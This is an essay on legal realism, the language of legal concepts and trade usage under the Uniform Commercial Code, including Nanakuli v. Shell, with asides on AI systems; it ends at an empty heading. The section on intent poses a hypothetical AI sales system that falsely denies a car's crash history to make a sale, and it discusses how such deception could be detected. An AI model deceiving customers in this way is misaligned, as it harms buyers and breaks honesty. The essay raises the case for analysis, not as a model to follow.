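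Felix Cohen had the same worry about "Palmolive". Once judges call a name property, the other rights of ownership seem to follow, whether or not anyone has asked if they should. Waldron (2000), in *"Transcendental Nonsense" and System in the Law*, defends technical vocabulary because it shows how legal doctrines are connected. The phrase "doing business" shows the risk of using one term across several doctrines. According to *Hartstein v. Seidenbach's Inc.*, courts used it to decide whether a company needed a license, owed a tax or could receive a summons. They often applied the stricter licensing and tax standards to the summons, although less business activity was enough for that.

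Hart's defense was close to Ross's. According to Toomey (2026), in *Theories of Meaning, Theories of Law*, Hart held that legal concepts can have a describable social meaning without referring to any entity in the world. Kelly, in *Legal Concepts, Logical Functions and Statements of Fact*, explains that Hart thought it hopeless to look for the thing that "corporation" or "right" stands for. Bentham had joked that one might as well try to define "through" by completing the sentence "a through is a ...". Hart's method was to take a whole sentence and say when it is true. In cricket, "he is out" is true if the ball hit the wicket, or a fielder caught it, or the batsman was stumped or run out. Someone who says "he is out" is drawing a conclusion from one of these events under the rules, not describing the event.

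On this account, "the corporation is here" can be a meaningful conclusion, like "he is out" in cricket, which anyone who knows the conditions can check. But the laws of cricket list the ways of being out, and Cardozo had no such list for a corporation's being "here". The problem also differs from doubt at the edges of an ordinary word, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle, because ordinary speakers have no settled use of "here" for companies that a court could start from. Ross and Hart show why a legal system needs connecting words, but Cohen's criticism stands where a court still has to decide what the conditions are.

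### What became of "presence"

Some judges already treated "presence" as shorthand. In *Hutchinson v. Chase & Gilbert* (1930), excerpted on the case-law site Go Syfert, a federal appeals court required a corporation to have continuous dealings in the state, "enough to demand a trial away from its home". The court thought this was the controlling consideration and that "presence" was a short way of expressing it.

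The US Supreme Court adopted much the same view in *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945). The state of Washington wanted unemployment contributions from a St. Louis shoe company that had about a dozen salesmen in the state but no office. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that calling the company present in Washington was "to beg the question to be decided". The Constitution required the company to have enough contact with the state to make the suit consistent with "fair play and substantial justice". The inconvenience to the company was relevant to that test. Stone upheld the state's claim, which arose from the salesmen's work.

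New York kept applying *Tauza* to claims unrelated to a company's local business. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company can be sued on such claims only where it is "at home", which normally means where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Under that rule, eight salesmen in the Equitable Building would almost certainly not be enough. A federal appeals court soon noted "some tension" between *Daimler* and *Tauza*, as quoted on Go Syfert's page on *Tauza v. Susquehanna Coal Co.*

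The language of location has returned, but Cohen would have less to complain about this time. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg tied "at home" to a company's place of incorporation and its principal place of business, which are usually easy to look up. She also justified the test on the ground that companies should be able to predict where they can be sued on any claim.

Plaintiffs then turned to the concept of consent. In *Aybar v. Aybar*, which arose from a car crash in Virginia, they argued that Ford and Goodyear had consented to any suit in New York by registering to do business there. A trial judge agreed, relying on a 1916 decision that Cardozo had also used in *Tauza*. The state's highest court disagreed in 2021, and nobody tried to settle the question by finding out whether anyone at Ford had actually been willing to be sued there.

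### Intent, agent and person

Consent and intent are ordinarily states of a person's mind. Hasnas describes a long debate among philosophers about whether companies can have intentions. Peter French argued that they can, because a company's decision procedures combine what its employees do into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez denied that a company can bear moral responsibility, because it has no body of its own to move. Thomas Donaldson pointed out that a computer alphabetizing names can also be said to act intentionally, though nobody would call it a moral person. Hasnas thinks these philosophers repeat the mistake in *Tauza* by checking whether companies have the properties a responsible being must have, when they should ask what would follow from holding a company responsible.

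Similar questions now arise about AI. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn that concepts such as intent and *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require, may not suit AI systems. They add that the law does not currently treat these systems as legal actors with their own duties. One option they discuss is to design a system to follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. Like California's Senate Bill 53, this option raises the question of how much of a human mind to imagine the system having.

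Suppose a used-car dealer gives an AI sales system this instruction: "An agent must not make a false statement to any person with intent to induce a purchase." A customer asks whether a car has ever been in a crash. The system answers no, although the dealer's files include an invoice for crash repairs, and the customer buys the car. An engineer could read every log and find the invoice, the question and the answer, but no entry marked "intent". Researchers might detect some internal signal that accompanies the model's false statements, but they would still have to decide whether that signal counts as intent.

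What they should look for depends on why the rule requires intent:

- If the dealer mainly wants to protect buyers, it can count a false answer as intended whenever the system had access to the truth and the answer was likely to help a sale. A careless error then counts as much as a calculated one.
- If the point is to separate cheating from honest error, so that the dealer knows whether to retrain the model or repair its file search, a test could vary what the buyer wants. Some buyers might want a crashed car for parts. A model that denies crashes only to buyers who would mind them is adjusting its answers to the sale. One that misreads invoices equally often for everyone is just unreliable.
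- If the point is to identify someone who deserves punishment, perhaps no current system has the required state of mind, and the instruction would forbid nothing.

The purpose also affects what the system should do before it speaks. If the purpose is to protect buyers, the system should search the files before answering, but if it is to avoid cheating, the system may answer from what it already has, provided it doesn't slant the answer toward a sale. The instruction alone doesn't settle which purpose applies, and more legal text might not either, because courts require intent for several reasons, including deciding whom to punish and who should pay.

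"Agent" is easier to interpret. In American law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and under their control, and the leading restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool. Under that definition, the instruction would not apply to the system at all, which the dealer plainly didn't want. "Person" could cause more trouble if the customer sends an AI shopping assistant to ask about the car, because the false answer then reaches only a program. Someone reading the word literally could say that the system has told no person anything, but someone concerned with the buyer's money would say that this makes no difference.

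The dealer could follow Ross and write a rule that states only conditions and consequences. If an answer about a car's history contradicts a record the system can open, the system must correct the answer, tell the customer and alert the dealer. The dealer could keep the word "intent" as a label for the condition or drop it. But the rule doesn't cover a system that truthfully praises a car's new paint and never mentions its crash, and whoever decides that case will need to know why the dealer wanted the rule.

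## Promises not to compete, and why appeals are predictable anyway

Oliphant thought courts were more consistent than their opinions made them look. His best example was a set of old cases on promises not to compete. Some courts had enforced these promises and others had refused, and lawyers thought the decisions contradicted each other. Oliphant ignored the opinions and compared the facts. In the passage that Leiter quotes, he reported that all the promises the courts refused to enforce came from employees who had agreed not to compete with their employer after leaving the job, while all the promises they enforced came from people who had sold a business and agreed not to compete with the buyer.

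Suppose a baker sells her shop. Much of what the buyer pays for is the customers' habit of coming in, and if the baker could open next door a week later, the buyer would have paid mostly for ovens. Buyers would then offer less, so sellers also gain from being able to make a binding promise. An assistant who makes the same promise when he takes a job at the bakery has sold nothing and may know no other trade. Oliphant's own reasons were brief. He said that economic reality made the courts right about sellers, and that guild regulations, which the opinions did not mention, made them right about employees. (Leiter takes "guild" to mean a labor union, but for old cases a craft guild seems more likely.)

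### Situation types

The sale of a business and the departure of an employee are two situation types within one official legal category. Some realists organized their teaching around such types. Leon Green's 1931 casebook on torts, the law of civil wrongs, had chapters on surgical operations, the keeping of animals, and traffic, while other casebooks had chapters on negligence and intentional harm. A situation type still leaves out most of what makes a case unique. The assistant's sick child and the baker's bad temper are what Llewellyn called "fireside" equities, which may move a judge in one case but do not produce a pattern.

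Radin suggests that a judge calls to mind a familiar transaction, which explains how courts could follow such a pattern without anyone stating it. A judge who had handled sales of shops as a lawyer would know what buyers expect for their money, and would probably see the baker's case as a sale gone wrong before thinking about restraints of trade. Leiter writes that in cases like the baker's the courts "found a way" to enforce the promise. They could do so without noticing the distinction, as long as each type of case reminded most judges of the same kind of transaction.

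A pattern found by rereading decided cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader who compares enough facts will usually find some difference between the winners and the losers. New cases are a better test, especially if the possible explanations predict different results. For example, a partner who leaves a firm and takes payment for her share is both a seller and a worker. If courts enforce her promise not to compete, the payment probably matters more to them than her loss of livelihood. The pattern can also change. Most American states now enforce an employee's promise if its length and area are reasonable, though judges still examine it more strictly than a seller's.

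### Llewellyn's defense of the appeal courts

Llewellyn built a general theory on situation types in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He thought American lawyers had lost faith that anyone could foresee what appeal courts would do, and he set out to show that their decisions were foreseeable, or "reckonable". He thought it was not enough for the law to be steady over decades, since that would comfort a person with a pending lawsuit about as much as a long-run economic trend comforts a businessman considering one venture. Haseltine's *The Pursuit of Reckonability* makes the same point from the position of a practicing lawyer, who wants to tell a client which rule a court will apply in that client's case.

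The book's central idea is situation sense, a judge's trained grasp of what kind of situation a case presents and what result would be sound. Llewellyn based this idea on the work of Levin Goldschmidt, a German historian of commercial law, who wrote that every fact-pattern of common life "carries within itself its appropriate, natural rules". Becht (1962), in *A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"*, notes that Llewellyn offers no other philosophical support for it. In the baker's case, a judge with situation sense would ask how sales of shops work and what rule would serve them well, then see how far the precedents allow that rule.

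Llewellyn expected situation types to influence appeal judges more than fireside equities (a party's personal troubles) do. He compared the first influence to a smooth ocean current and the second to an undertow, which people notice and resist. A judge who feels sorry for the assistant knows to distrust the feeling, but has no reason to distrust the thought that assistants in general need to be able to change jobs, because a court that makes rules ought to consider this.

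How openly a court uses situation sense depends on its style, by which Llewellyn meant a period's whole way of deciding cases, not its prose. In the grand style, which he thought prevailed from the early nineteenth century until about the 1870s, courts respected precedents but tested them. They considered the reputation of the judge who wrote the opinion, whether the rule fitted a sensible broader principle, and what consequences the rule would have. In the formal style, which followed, courts treated the rules as decisive, left policy to the legislature, and wrote opinions as if no other answer were possible. Llewellyn believed that courts had been returning to the grand style for decades, and that lawyers mistook the change for arbitrariness.

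Llewellyn thought the grand style was more predictable than the formal style. Covell (2000) sets out his three reasons in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*. First, the grand style reduces a major source of uncertainty, the conflict between what the authorities seem to require and what seems just. Second, a court that has to satisfy a rule's reason as well as its wording has fewer readings to choose from. Third, courts in the grand style keep improving their rules, until even a mediocre judge can apply them with the same results as a good one.

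Llewellyn thought rules remained important despite situation sense. He argued that when a rule fits the situation, a lawyer can foresee both the result and the direction the law will take. When it doesn't fit, the forecast depends on other things, including how well the rule is drafted. The best rules, in his view, state their reason and scope on their face. He held that such rules bring both predictability and justice, a principle he called "the law of the singing reason", but he admitted that they were rare.

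Llewellyn was less optimistic about statutes. He thought courts felt less free to use situation sense on a fixed text, so they used it unevenly, and lawyers found it harder to predict when they would. If he was right, an AI system that learns from past decisions would have a less consistent practice to imitate in statutory cases than in case law.

Covell reads the book as a retreat from the realism of the 1930s, which he thinks implied that judging was more or less arbitrary, but Llewellyn called the book a product of legal realism. He already thought in the 1930s that lawyers could often foresee results that doctrine left open, so the change seems smaller than Covell suggests. The book mainly tries to explain why they can foresee these results.

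### The opinions he read

Llewellyn drew his evidence from published opinions, many of them taken in order from the law reports. He collected 64 techniques that courts use on precedents, from simply following them to "killing" them, to show how much freedom the doctrine of precedent leaves. In a sample from Illinois, however, he counted 39 plain citations of earlier cases as authority and only 15 uses of any other technique. He argued that law changes even when courts simply follow precedent, because they can classify new facts differently while citing the same rule.

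To find out how common situation sense was, he chose fifteen states, three from each of five regions. In each, he read recent decisions until he found four that openly used situation sense to test or shape a rule. The fewer he had to read, the more typical he considered the practice. He judged eleven of the fifteen samples "striking and conclusive". Washington's court used situation sense unusually often and Alabama's hardly at all, while Indiana, Missouri and Kansas gave his thesis only mild support.

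He concluded from this that lawyers could predict appeals with reasonable accuracy. He thought an average lawyer could learn the method in a few hours by rereading opinions for what had troubled the court and what had helped it. He made an exception for cases where good sense supports more than one outcome, because a forecaster then has to know how the particular court will see the matter, and even then the prediction is uncertain.

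The samples do not really test this conclusion. They show how often judges wrote about situations, but Llewellyn decided which passages counted, and he knew who had won. Becht defends the method by arguing that statistics would require either too many fine categories or a few crude ones that hide important differences. But Llewellyn could have run a simpler test by giving lawyers the record and the briefs before the decision and counting their correct forecasts. Researchers have since tried something similar with statistical models.

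### Whose sense of the situation?

Leiter finds Llewellyn's later notion of situation sense "cryptic". In Radin's version, judges recognize a situation from past experience, which an outsider can investigate, for example by checking whether former company lawyers and former union lawyers sort the same cases differently. In Llewellyn's later version, as Leiter reads it, judges have a special faculty for detecting laws already present in the facts. If two judges detect different laws, it is hard to see how anyone could find out which one is wrong. Judge Charles Clark and David Trubek, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, called the idea unrealistic and dangerous.

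Situation sense also makes decisions predictable only if judges recognize the same situations. In the same case, one judge may see an assistant walking off with his employer's customers, while another sees a man who can no longer work at his trade. Neither has to be biased for or against this particular assistant. American appeal judges in 1960 were nearly all white men, so their agreement may have reflected a shared background more than the facts. Felix Cohen complained in 1935 that no publication listed judges' political, economic and professional backgrounds, which he evidently thought would help explain their decisions. The realists also took their best examples from commercial law, where judges may agree more readily than about constitutional rights.

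Another limit of situation sense is that a judge can use it skillfully and still reach a bad result. Llewellyn admired the New York judge Esek Cowen's opinion in *Hartfield v. Roper* (1839), which held that a small child could not recover damages from a stranger if the parents' carelessness had contributed to the injury. Cowen based his reasons on American conditions of the time, and courts later abandoned the rule. Llewellyn allowed that the rule might have been wrong even in 1839, but he valued the opinion because later readers could see what the rule was for and were therefore less likely to misapply it.

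Llewellyn conceded that no rule can determine how broadly a court should define a situation. The baker's case might be about shops, or about every sale of a business, including a doctor's practice. He advised courts to go only as far as they understood the whole situation, and to choose the narrower version when in doubt. This is sensible advice, but judges must still choose how broadly to read a case, much as they must choose among Oliphant's six rules about the father and the broken engagement.

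### Writing a situation type into a rule

Once someone has noticed a situation type, a legislature can write it into a statute. In 1872, more than fifty years before Oliphant's address, California did this for promises not to compete. Its Civil Code voided contracts that keep a person out of a lawful trade, except when that person sold the goodwill of a business. A reader could use that exception to distinguish the baker who sold her business from her assistant, without needing situation sense.

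This is less of an objection to the realists than it seems, because many of them wanted such rules. Leiter reports that Charles Alan Wright, a president of the American Law Institute, observed that the institute's restatements of the law had gradually become more fact-specific. When situations were too varied to list, Llewellyn preferred a general instruction to apply the standards of the trade, as in the commercial code he helped draft. But the objection does limit what realism can show about legal texts in general, because a gap between the old rule and the decisions may only mean that the old rule was badly written.

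The California rule also shows the limits of written rules. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical group had required a doctor to buy some of its shares and to sell them back if he left. By then the exception covered shareholders who sold all their shares, so its wording applied to the doctor. The appeals court treated the share arrangement as a sham and refused to enforce his promise not to compete, which required knowing what the exception was for.

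A legislature could respond by adding a rule about sham sales, or by stating that the exception exists so that buyers get the goodwill they pay for. Either change would have made the doctor's case easy, but not the case of a founder who sells her company and stays on as a manager, with part of the price paid as salary. Each addition to the text makes more cases easy, but people who draft contracts design new arrangements around it.

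A language model with full reports of the old cases could probably find Oliphant's pattern, since the opinions usually identify the parties. But the opinions never mentioned the guild regulations, so the model could not learn the reason for the pattern unless someone supplied it from another source. Without that reason, it might keep predicting that courts would release employees from their promises even after the regulations had lapsed.

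### Fourteen steadying factors

In addition to situation sense, Llewellyn listed fourteen steadying factors, features of American appeal courts that make decisions more predictable even though doctrine leaves room for different outcomes. The table sorts them by what could give a similar steadiness to a different decision-maker, such as an AI system. The sorting is not Llewellyn's, and some factors could go in more than one group.

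| Steadying factor | How it works in an appeal court | What could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal doctrine | Rules and principles settle clear cases and limit the choices in doubtful ones | Text |
| Law-conditioned officials | Judges have learned to see disputes as American lawyers do | Training |
| Known doctrinal techniques | Judges use accepted methods on precedents and statutes | Training |
| Responsibility for justice | Judges feel a duty to reach a just result | Training |
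| One single right answer | Judges work on the assumption that each case has one | Training |
| Period style | Judges of the same period share a general way of working | Training |
| Opinion of the court | Published reasons indicate how the court will treat similar cases | Institution |
| Frozen record from below | The parties cannot add new facts on appeal | Institution |
| Issues fixed in advance | Lawyers narrow and word the questions beforehand | Institution |
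| Adversary argument | Lawyers for both sides gather authorities and point out consequences | Institution |
| Group decision | Several judges together tend to be less extreme than one | Institution |
| Judicial security and honesty | Judges have protection against people who dislike their rulings | Institution |
| Known bench | Lawyers can study the habits of the judges on a court | Institution |
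| Professional judicial office | The job puts pressure on its holder to be impartial | Institution |

Llewellyn himself qualified most of the factors that he thought made appeals predictable. Doctrine often supports either side, judges sometimes sense facts that are not in the record, and the duty to do justice can conflict with the duty to follow the law. He considered judicial office the most important factor but granted that judges' personalities still differ.

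Of these factors, only legal doctrine is mainly a matter of text. A developer could also give a model Llewellyn's list of 64 techniques, but the list doesn't say when to use which. A single sentence can tell a model to assume that every case has one right answer, but whether the model then reasons that way depends on its training. Training on legal writing probably gives a model much of what the five training factors give judges, although the model learns from opinions of every period and somebody has to choose which style it should follow. The eight institutional factors depend on what other people do. A rule requiring three judges has no steadying effect unless someone convenes them, and published reasons have little effect unless people read them and object when the next decision is inconsistent.

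### How far advocates sway a model

Adversary argument helps a court see the relevant authorities, which could make its decisions more predictable, but it may also make them less predictable because the result may depend on who is arguing. Llewellyn knew this and complained of overskilled lawyers who slant what the court needs to know and underskilled ones who don't know that the background matters. In his New York examples about sealed contracts and sending money abroad, an observer could have predicted the courts' change of direction only by assuming that able lawyers would present the facts well.

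Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this effect in language models that act as judges. To find questions on which competent lawyers disagree, they chose fifteen appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, with each model arguing both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then gave twenty judge models, counting versions with different reasoning settings separately, a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates, which were randomly assigned to the parties.

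If a judge model paid no attention to the quality of argument, each advocate would win about half the time, because each would get the better side of a case equally often. Suttle and Lillis therefore defined persuadability as the distance from an even split. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* contests, it is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

An advocate who wins 75 contests out of 100 gives a score of 0.25, and the highest possible score is 0.5.

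All twenty judges were persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. With the most persuadable judge, a party's choice of advocate mattered far more than which side of the case it was on.

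A low score is not always a good sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when set to reason as little as possible, but this seems to be mainly because it failed to distinguish the better advocate from the worse one. When the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments, it changed its decision 58 percent of the time. They also had each model decide a case without any arguments and then showed it only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano switched in 82 percent of these trials, compared with between 7 and 19 percent for the large commercial models.

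Reversing the order changed at least 11 percent of decisions for every judge model. Suttle and Lillis attribute these changes to the order, but some are probably random. A model that departs from its usual answer one time in ten will give different answers in nearly two out of ten pairs of runs, even if nothing changes between them. Several of the models were about that inconsistent without arguments. Randomness is a weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time without arguments but changed 16 to 18 percent of its decisions when the order was reversed.

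Being open to persuasion is part of a judge's job, so it matters what persuaded the models. Legal substance seems to have played some part. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without one in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins. Two law graduates who compared arguments both preferred GPT-5.1's overall, as the judge models did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, and they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. The study did not include human judges, who might also be easily swayed in cases this hard. Newer models may well be harder to sway.

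The experiment gave the models several of Llewellyn's institutional factors, including a fixed account of the facts, a question worded in advance and argument from both sides. The choice of advocate still changed many results. The experiment lacked group decision, which a developer could supply with a panel of models, preferably different ones, since copies of one model would tend to share its weaknesses. A court could also run every case with the arguments in both orders and send it to a person if the results differed. A known bench would be harder to provide because models get replaced. Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable before Suttle and Lillis could test argument order, so they had to use its successor. A lawyer who had spent months studying how the old model decided cases would have had to start again.

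## Nanakuli v. Shell Oil and a commercial code that relies on trade practice

Llewellyn doubted that courts would use situation sense consistently when applying a fixed statutory text, but he had the chance to write one himself. From the early 1940s he was the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that takes effect in a state when its legislature enacts it. Every state except Louisiana has enacted Article 2, which covers the sale of goods. Its provisions direct judges to find out how people in the trade behave.

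Leiter sees this as a direct application of realism. If judges in commercial cases already tend to enforce business norms, a statute that requires them to do so will fit their decisions better than one based on abstract doctrine. Such a statute also lets judges enforce those norms openly, rather than through an unrelated rule, as the New York judges did in the cases about rejected shipments.

### A statute that points outside itself

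Under the Code, an agreement is "the bargain of the parties in fact", which may include more than they wrote down. To find the rest, a court can look at three kinds of conduct:

- Usage of trade is a practice with "such regularity of observance in a place, vocation or trade" that a party may fairly expect it this time too.
- Course of dealing is "a sequence of previous conduct between the parties", meaning conduct before the contract in dispute.
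- Course of performance is what one party has repeatedly done under the contract in dispute while the other knew about it and did not object.

Suppose a bakery orders 100 sacks of flour a month from a mill, and the mill delivers 98. If mills in the region regularly treat 98 as a full order, that is a usage of trade. If the bakery accepted 98 sacks without complaint under last year's contract, that is a course of dealing. If it has done so every month under this year's contract, that is a course of performance. A court must read the written terms and the conduct as consistent wherever it reasonably can. Where it can't, the written terms come first, then course of performance, then course of dealing, and usage comes last. (A later revision of the Code rearranged these provisions, which appear here as they stood in 1981.)

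The Code also requires everyone who performs or enforces a contract to act in good faith. For merchants, this includes "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade". According to the drafters' official comments, a usage qualifies if "the great majority of decent dealers" observe it, even if it is not ancient or universal. Applying that test requires deciding which dealers are decent.

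Llewellyn did not expect lawyers to know trade practices. In early drafts of the Code, he proposed that panels of merchants decide questions such as whether goods met the standard of their trade. Critics thought the panels impractical and feared that they would infringe the right to an ordinary jury, and the proposal was dropped. Under the final Code, a party must prove the existence and scope of a trade usage as facts, usually to jurors who have never worked in the trade.

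### The price of asphalt on Oahu

A well-known test of these provisions is *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii and the western states. Nanakuli was the smaller of two large paving contractors on Oahu, and Shell wanted to sell more asphalt there. The companies worked so closely that Nanakuli painted its trucks "Shell white". Under a long-term contract signed in 1969, Nanakuli bought its asphalt from Shell at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery".

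Government agencies awarded the largest paving contracts on Oahu and did not let a paver charge more if its materials became more expensive. A paver that had bid assuming $44 asphalt took the loss if the price rose before it did the work. According to Nanakuli, the island's suppliers dealt with this through "price protection", which meant that after an increase they kept charging the old price for a few months, or for the tonnage the paver had already committed to bids and contracts.

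On December 31, 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, Shell wrote to Nanakuli that the price of asphalt would rise from $44 to $76 a ton the next day. The letter arrived on January 4. Nanakuli asked Shell to hold the old price for 7,200 tons, and Shell refused. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, slightly less than the full increase of $230,400 on that tonnage. The trial judge set the verdict aside. He thought the price term was clear, and he cited a 1970 letter in which Shell had told its Hawaiian customers that it would no longer guarantee prices without a firm contract for each project. The appeals court reinstated the verdict.

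Nanakuli had strong evidence of the practice. Managers from two suppliers of crushed rock, the other main ingredient of paving, testified that their companies had protected pavers since at least the early 1960s. The suppliers accepted a paver's own list of the jobs it had bid on, without asking for documents. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier in Hawaii, had protected Nanakuli's larger rival on 12,000 tons in March 1969, under a written contract that did not mention price protection. After its only two price increases under the contract before 1974, Shell itself had held the old price for Nanakuli, for four months in 1970 and three months in 1971. Shell could not point to any earlier case in which a supplier had refused price protection.

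The Shell managers who negotiated the contract had left by 1974. Their successors in California and Houston had not seen the contract before a Nanakuli executive flew out to meet them. One of them searched the files for written proof of past price protection but found nothing from before 1972, because Shell had reorganized its departments that year. He never asked Shell's representative in Hawaii, who had taken part in the earlier price holds.

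### How practice qualified a plain clause

Shell argued that its trade was selling asphalt, which would have limited the evidence to its own conduct and Chevron's. The trial judge had defined the trade as asphalt paving in Hawaii, so he admitted evidence about rock suppliers but excluded cement suppliers because pavers used little cement. The appeals court approved, reading "place, vocation or trade" to mean that a usage common in a place can bind a company from another trade that should have known about it. The choice resembles the one among Oliphant's six rules, since Shell belonged equally to the asphalt trade, the paving trade and the construction business. The court based its choice on conditions on Oahu, where there were two asphalt suppliers and two major pavers, and where Shell's representative visited Nanakuli's office at least once a week.

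Shell also argued that in 1970 and 1971 it had merely waived its rights, like a landlord who lets a tenant pay late one month. The drafters' comments favor this reading when conduct is ambiguous. The Ninth Circuit replied that the jury could find Shell's conduct unambiguous. Shell had held the price both times the issue arose, and one of its managers had written in 1970 that if the local representative couldn't "convince" Nanakuli to accept the increase at once, perhaps he could "bargain" over the date. The court took this to imply that Nanakuli had a right to some protection.

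This is weaker evidence than the court suggests, because people also bargain with customers they owe nothing. Shell gave up about $21,000 in total, at $5 a ton on 3,300 tons in 1970 and $4 a ton on 1,100 tons in 1971. A company might well spend that much on goodwill without thinking it had promised to spend eleven times as much.

The hardest question was whether price protection was consistent with a clause that set the price at delivery. The court held that a trade usage may qualify a written term but not totally negate it. Letting the buyer name the price would negate the clause, but price protection only made an exception for work the paver had already committed to at the old price.

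Whether price protection is an exception to the price clause or contradicts it depends on what one thinks the clause was for. The clause fixes the price at delivery rather than when the paver bids, so it matters only if the price changes in between. Price protection removes much of the clause's effect in those cases, leaving it to govern price cuts and work the paver has not yet bid on. The trial judge had doubted that price protection was consistent with the clause.

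Nanakuli also argued that Shell had broken its duty of good faith even if price protection was not part of the contract. Chevron had also raised its price to $76, but with at least six weeks' notice, while Shell gave none. The court accepted this argument as well. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but wrote separately that juries may not derive a term as specific as price protection from good faith unless the parties had clear notice of a well-established custom or some other objective standard.

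The appeals court held only that reasonable jurors could find that Shell had agreed to price protection. If the jurors had believed Shell's account of the earlier price holds, a verdict for Shell might also have survived an appeal. Because the Code made the pavers' practice relevant, the practice was not an extra-legal factor, but witnesses had to describe it and jurors had to decide how broadly it applied.

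### When the written term prevails

In *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster* (1971), a federal appeals court let a buyer of phosphate try to prove a trade usage that treated stated quantities as only projections. In *Southern Concrete Services v. Mableton Contractors* (1975), a federal court in Georgia excluded evidence of a very similar alleged usage, under which the quantities stated in concrete contracts bound neither side. The judge reasoned that such a practice would let either party abandon the contract's specifications, and tried to distinguish the contract from the one in *Columbia Nitrogen*. In *Nanakuli*, the Ninth Circuit found the differences between the two contracts very minor and thought that results should depend more on the strength of the evidence of usage.

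Many courts also read the duty of good faith more narrowly when a contract lets the seller set the price. In the Ninth Circuit's *Windy Cove, Inc. v. Circle K Stores Inc* (2024), California gas stations had agreed to pay Circle K's "price in effect" at delivery. The stations complained that Circle K charged more than other wholesalers and did not use the industry's standard pricing formula. The court applied the majority rule, under which such a price is presumed to be in good faith unless it is discriminatory or commercially unreasonable. Under this rule, a price within the range that competitors charge is reasonable, however the seller calculated it. The court cited *Nanakuli*, which applied Hawaii law, as a somewhat different approach.

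Circle K's prices were lower than those of at least one refiner, so the outcome of *Windy Cove* depended on whether refiners were its competitors. The court held that they were, and the stations lost. This broad definition of the competition helped the seller, unlike the broad definition of the trade in *Nanakuli*, which had helped the buyer.

### Hay, grain and the doubt about usages

In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy*, Lisa Bernstein (1999) challenged the assumption behind Article 2 that merchants have trade usages for courts to find. She studied debates from around 1900 in which hay, grain and feed, textile and silk merchants tried to write down the customs of their trades. She also used interviews and the testimony that merchant associations gave when Article 2 was under discussion. Kraus and Walt (1999), in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*,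 describe her evidence in detail but reject her conclusion.

Bernstein concluded that trade-wide usages were "a legal fiction rather than a merchant reality". A member of the National Hay Association told a convention that fewer than five of the men present would agree on which of twenty bales of different grades were No. 1 hay. Members also disagreed about whether a "carload" was ten tons or twelve. If merchants could not agree on what such words meant, a court that claims to have found the usage may be inventing it.

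Her other objection applies even where a practice is regular. In a 1996 study, she examined the arbitration system run by the National Grain and Feed Association. Its arbitrators apply written trade rules and contract terms strictly, and sometimes note that they may not consider a trade usage that conflicts with the contract. Grain merchants told her they preferred this to the Code's approach.

Bernstein explained the preference by distinguishing two kinds of norms. Merchants are flexible while they want to preserve a relationship, but they want to be able to rely on strict written terms when it ends or when the other side takes advantage of them. Kraus and Walt illustrate this with horse sellers who routinely take back lame horses but would all testify that they do so as a courtesy. A court that treats the courtesy as part of the contract enforces a term that nobody agreed to. It also gives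 sellers a reason to refuse the first favor, since two favors can become a duty. Shell made this kind of argument when it claimed that it had only waived its rights.

Kraus and Walt answer that the choice between relying on practice and relying on the plain meaning of the text depends on two costs. One is the expected cost of courts misreading contracts, *E*. The other is the cost to the parties of writing out what they want, *S*. Relying on practice is better when it saves more in writing than it loses in mistakes:

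*S*(text) − *S*(practice) > *E*(practice) − *E*(text)

Kraus and Walt grant that the right-hand side is probably positive, because a court that looks to practice can pick the wrong trade as well as misunderstand the right one. They object that critics ignore the left-hand side. Merchants use words that carry much shared understanding, some of which they could not easily write down or would not think to. But Kraus and Walt have no measurements of either side, and they describe the dispute as one between "competing empirical hunches".

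They reply that the hay merchants' debates reveal many conflicting local usages, and that the Code requires only a local usage. The associations were trying to unify these customs as markets became national, so their difficulties in 1900 are poor evidence about trade today. A vague usage can also settle some disputes. If half the trade thinks a carload is ten tons and half thinks it is twelve, a delivery of eight tons is still too small. That is true, but merchants are more likely to go to court over a delivery of ten tons, which the usage doesn't settle.

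The example of the grain merchants is harder to answer, because they paid to build an alternative. Kraus and Walt accept that this choice is fairly strong evidence that the alternative suits the people who made it. But they point out that the association took its written rules from trade practice. Its drafters had identified the relevant practices in advance, whereas under Article 2 a court does so afterwards. Doing this in advance is feasible when the members all make similar deals, but not for everyone who buys and sells goods. As for courtesies, Kraus and Walt suppose that most regular conduct reflects what merchants think they owe each other. To reduce mistakes, they suggest expert witnesses or a decision-maker with some expertise in the trade. Llewellyn's merchant panels would have provided such a decision-maker.

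The Oahu case supports the defenders because the usage plainly existed, in a market small enough for everyone to know it. But it also supports Bernstein. The parties could have written the usage down in one sentence, so leaving it out saved little effort, and its absence is some evidence that Shell did not want to be bound. The Ninth Circuit thought that companies with such a long and close relationship might well leave it out.

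### Instructing an AI agent to follow custom

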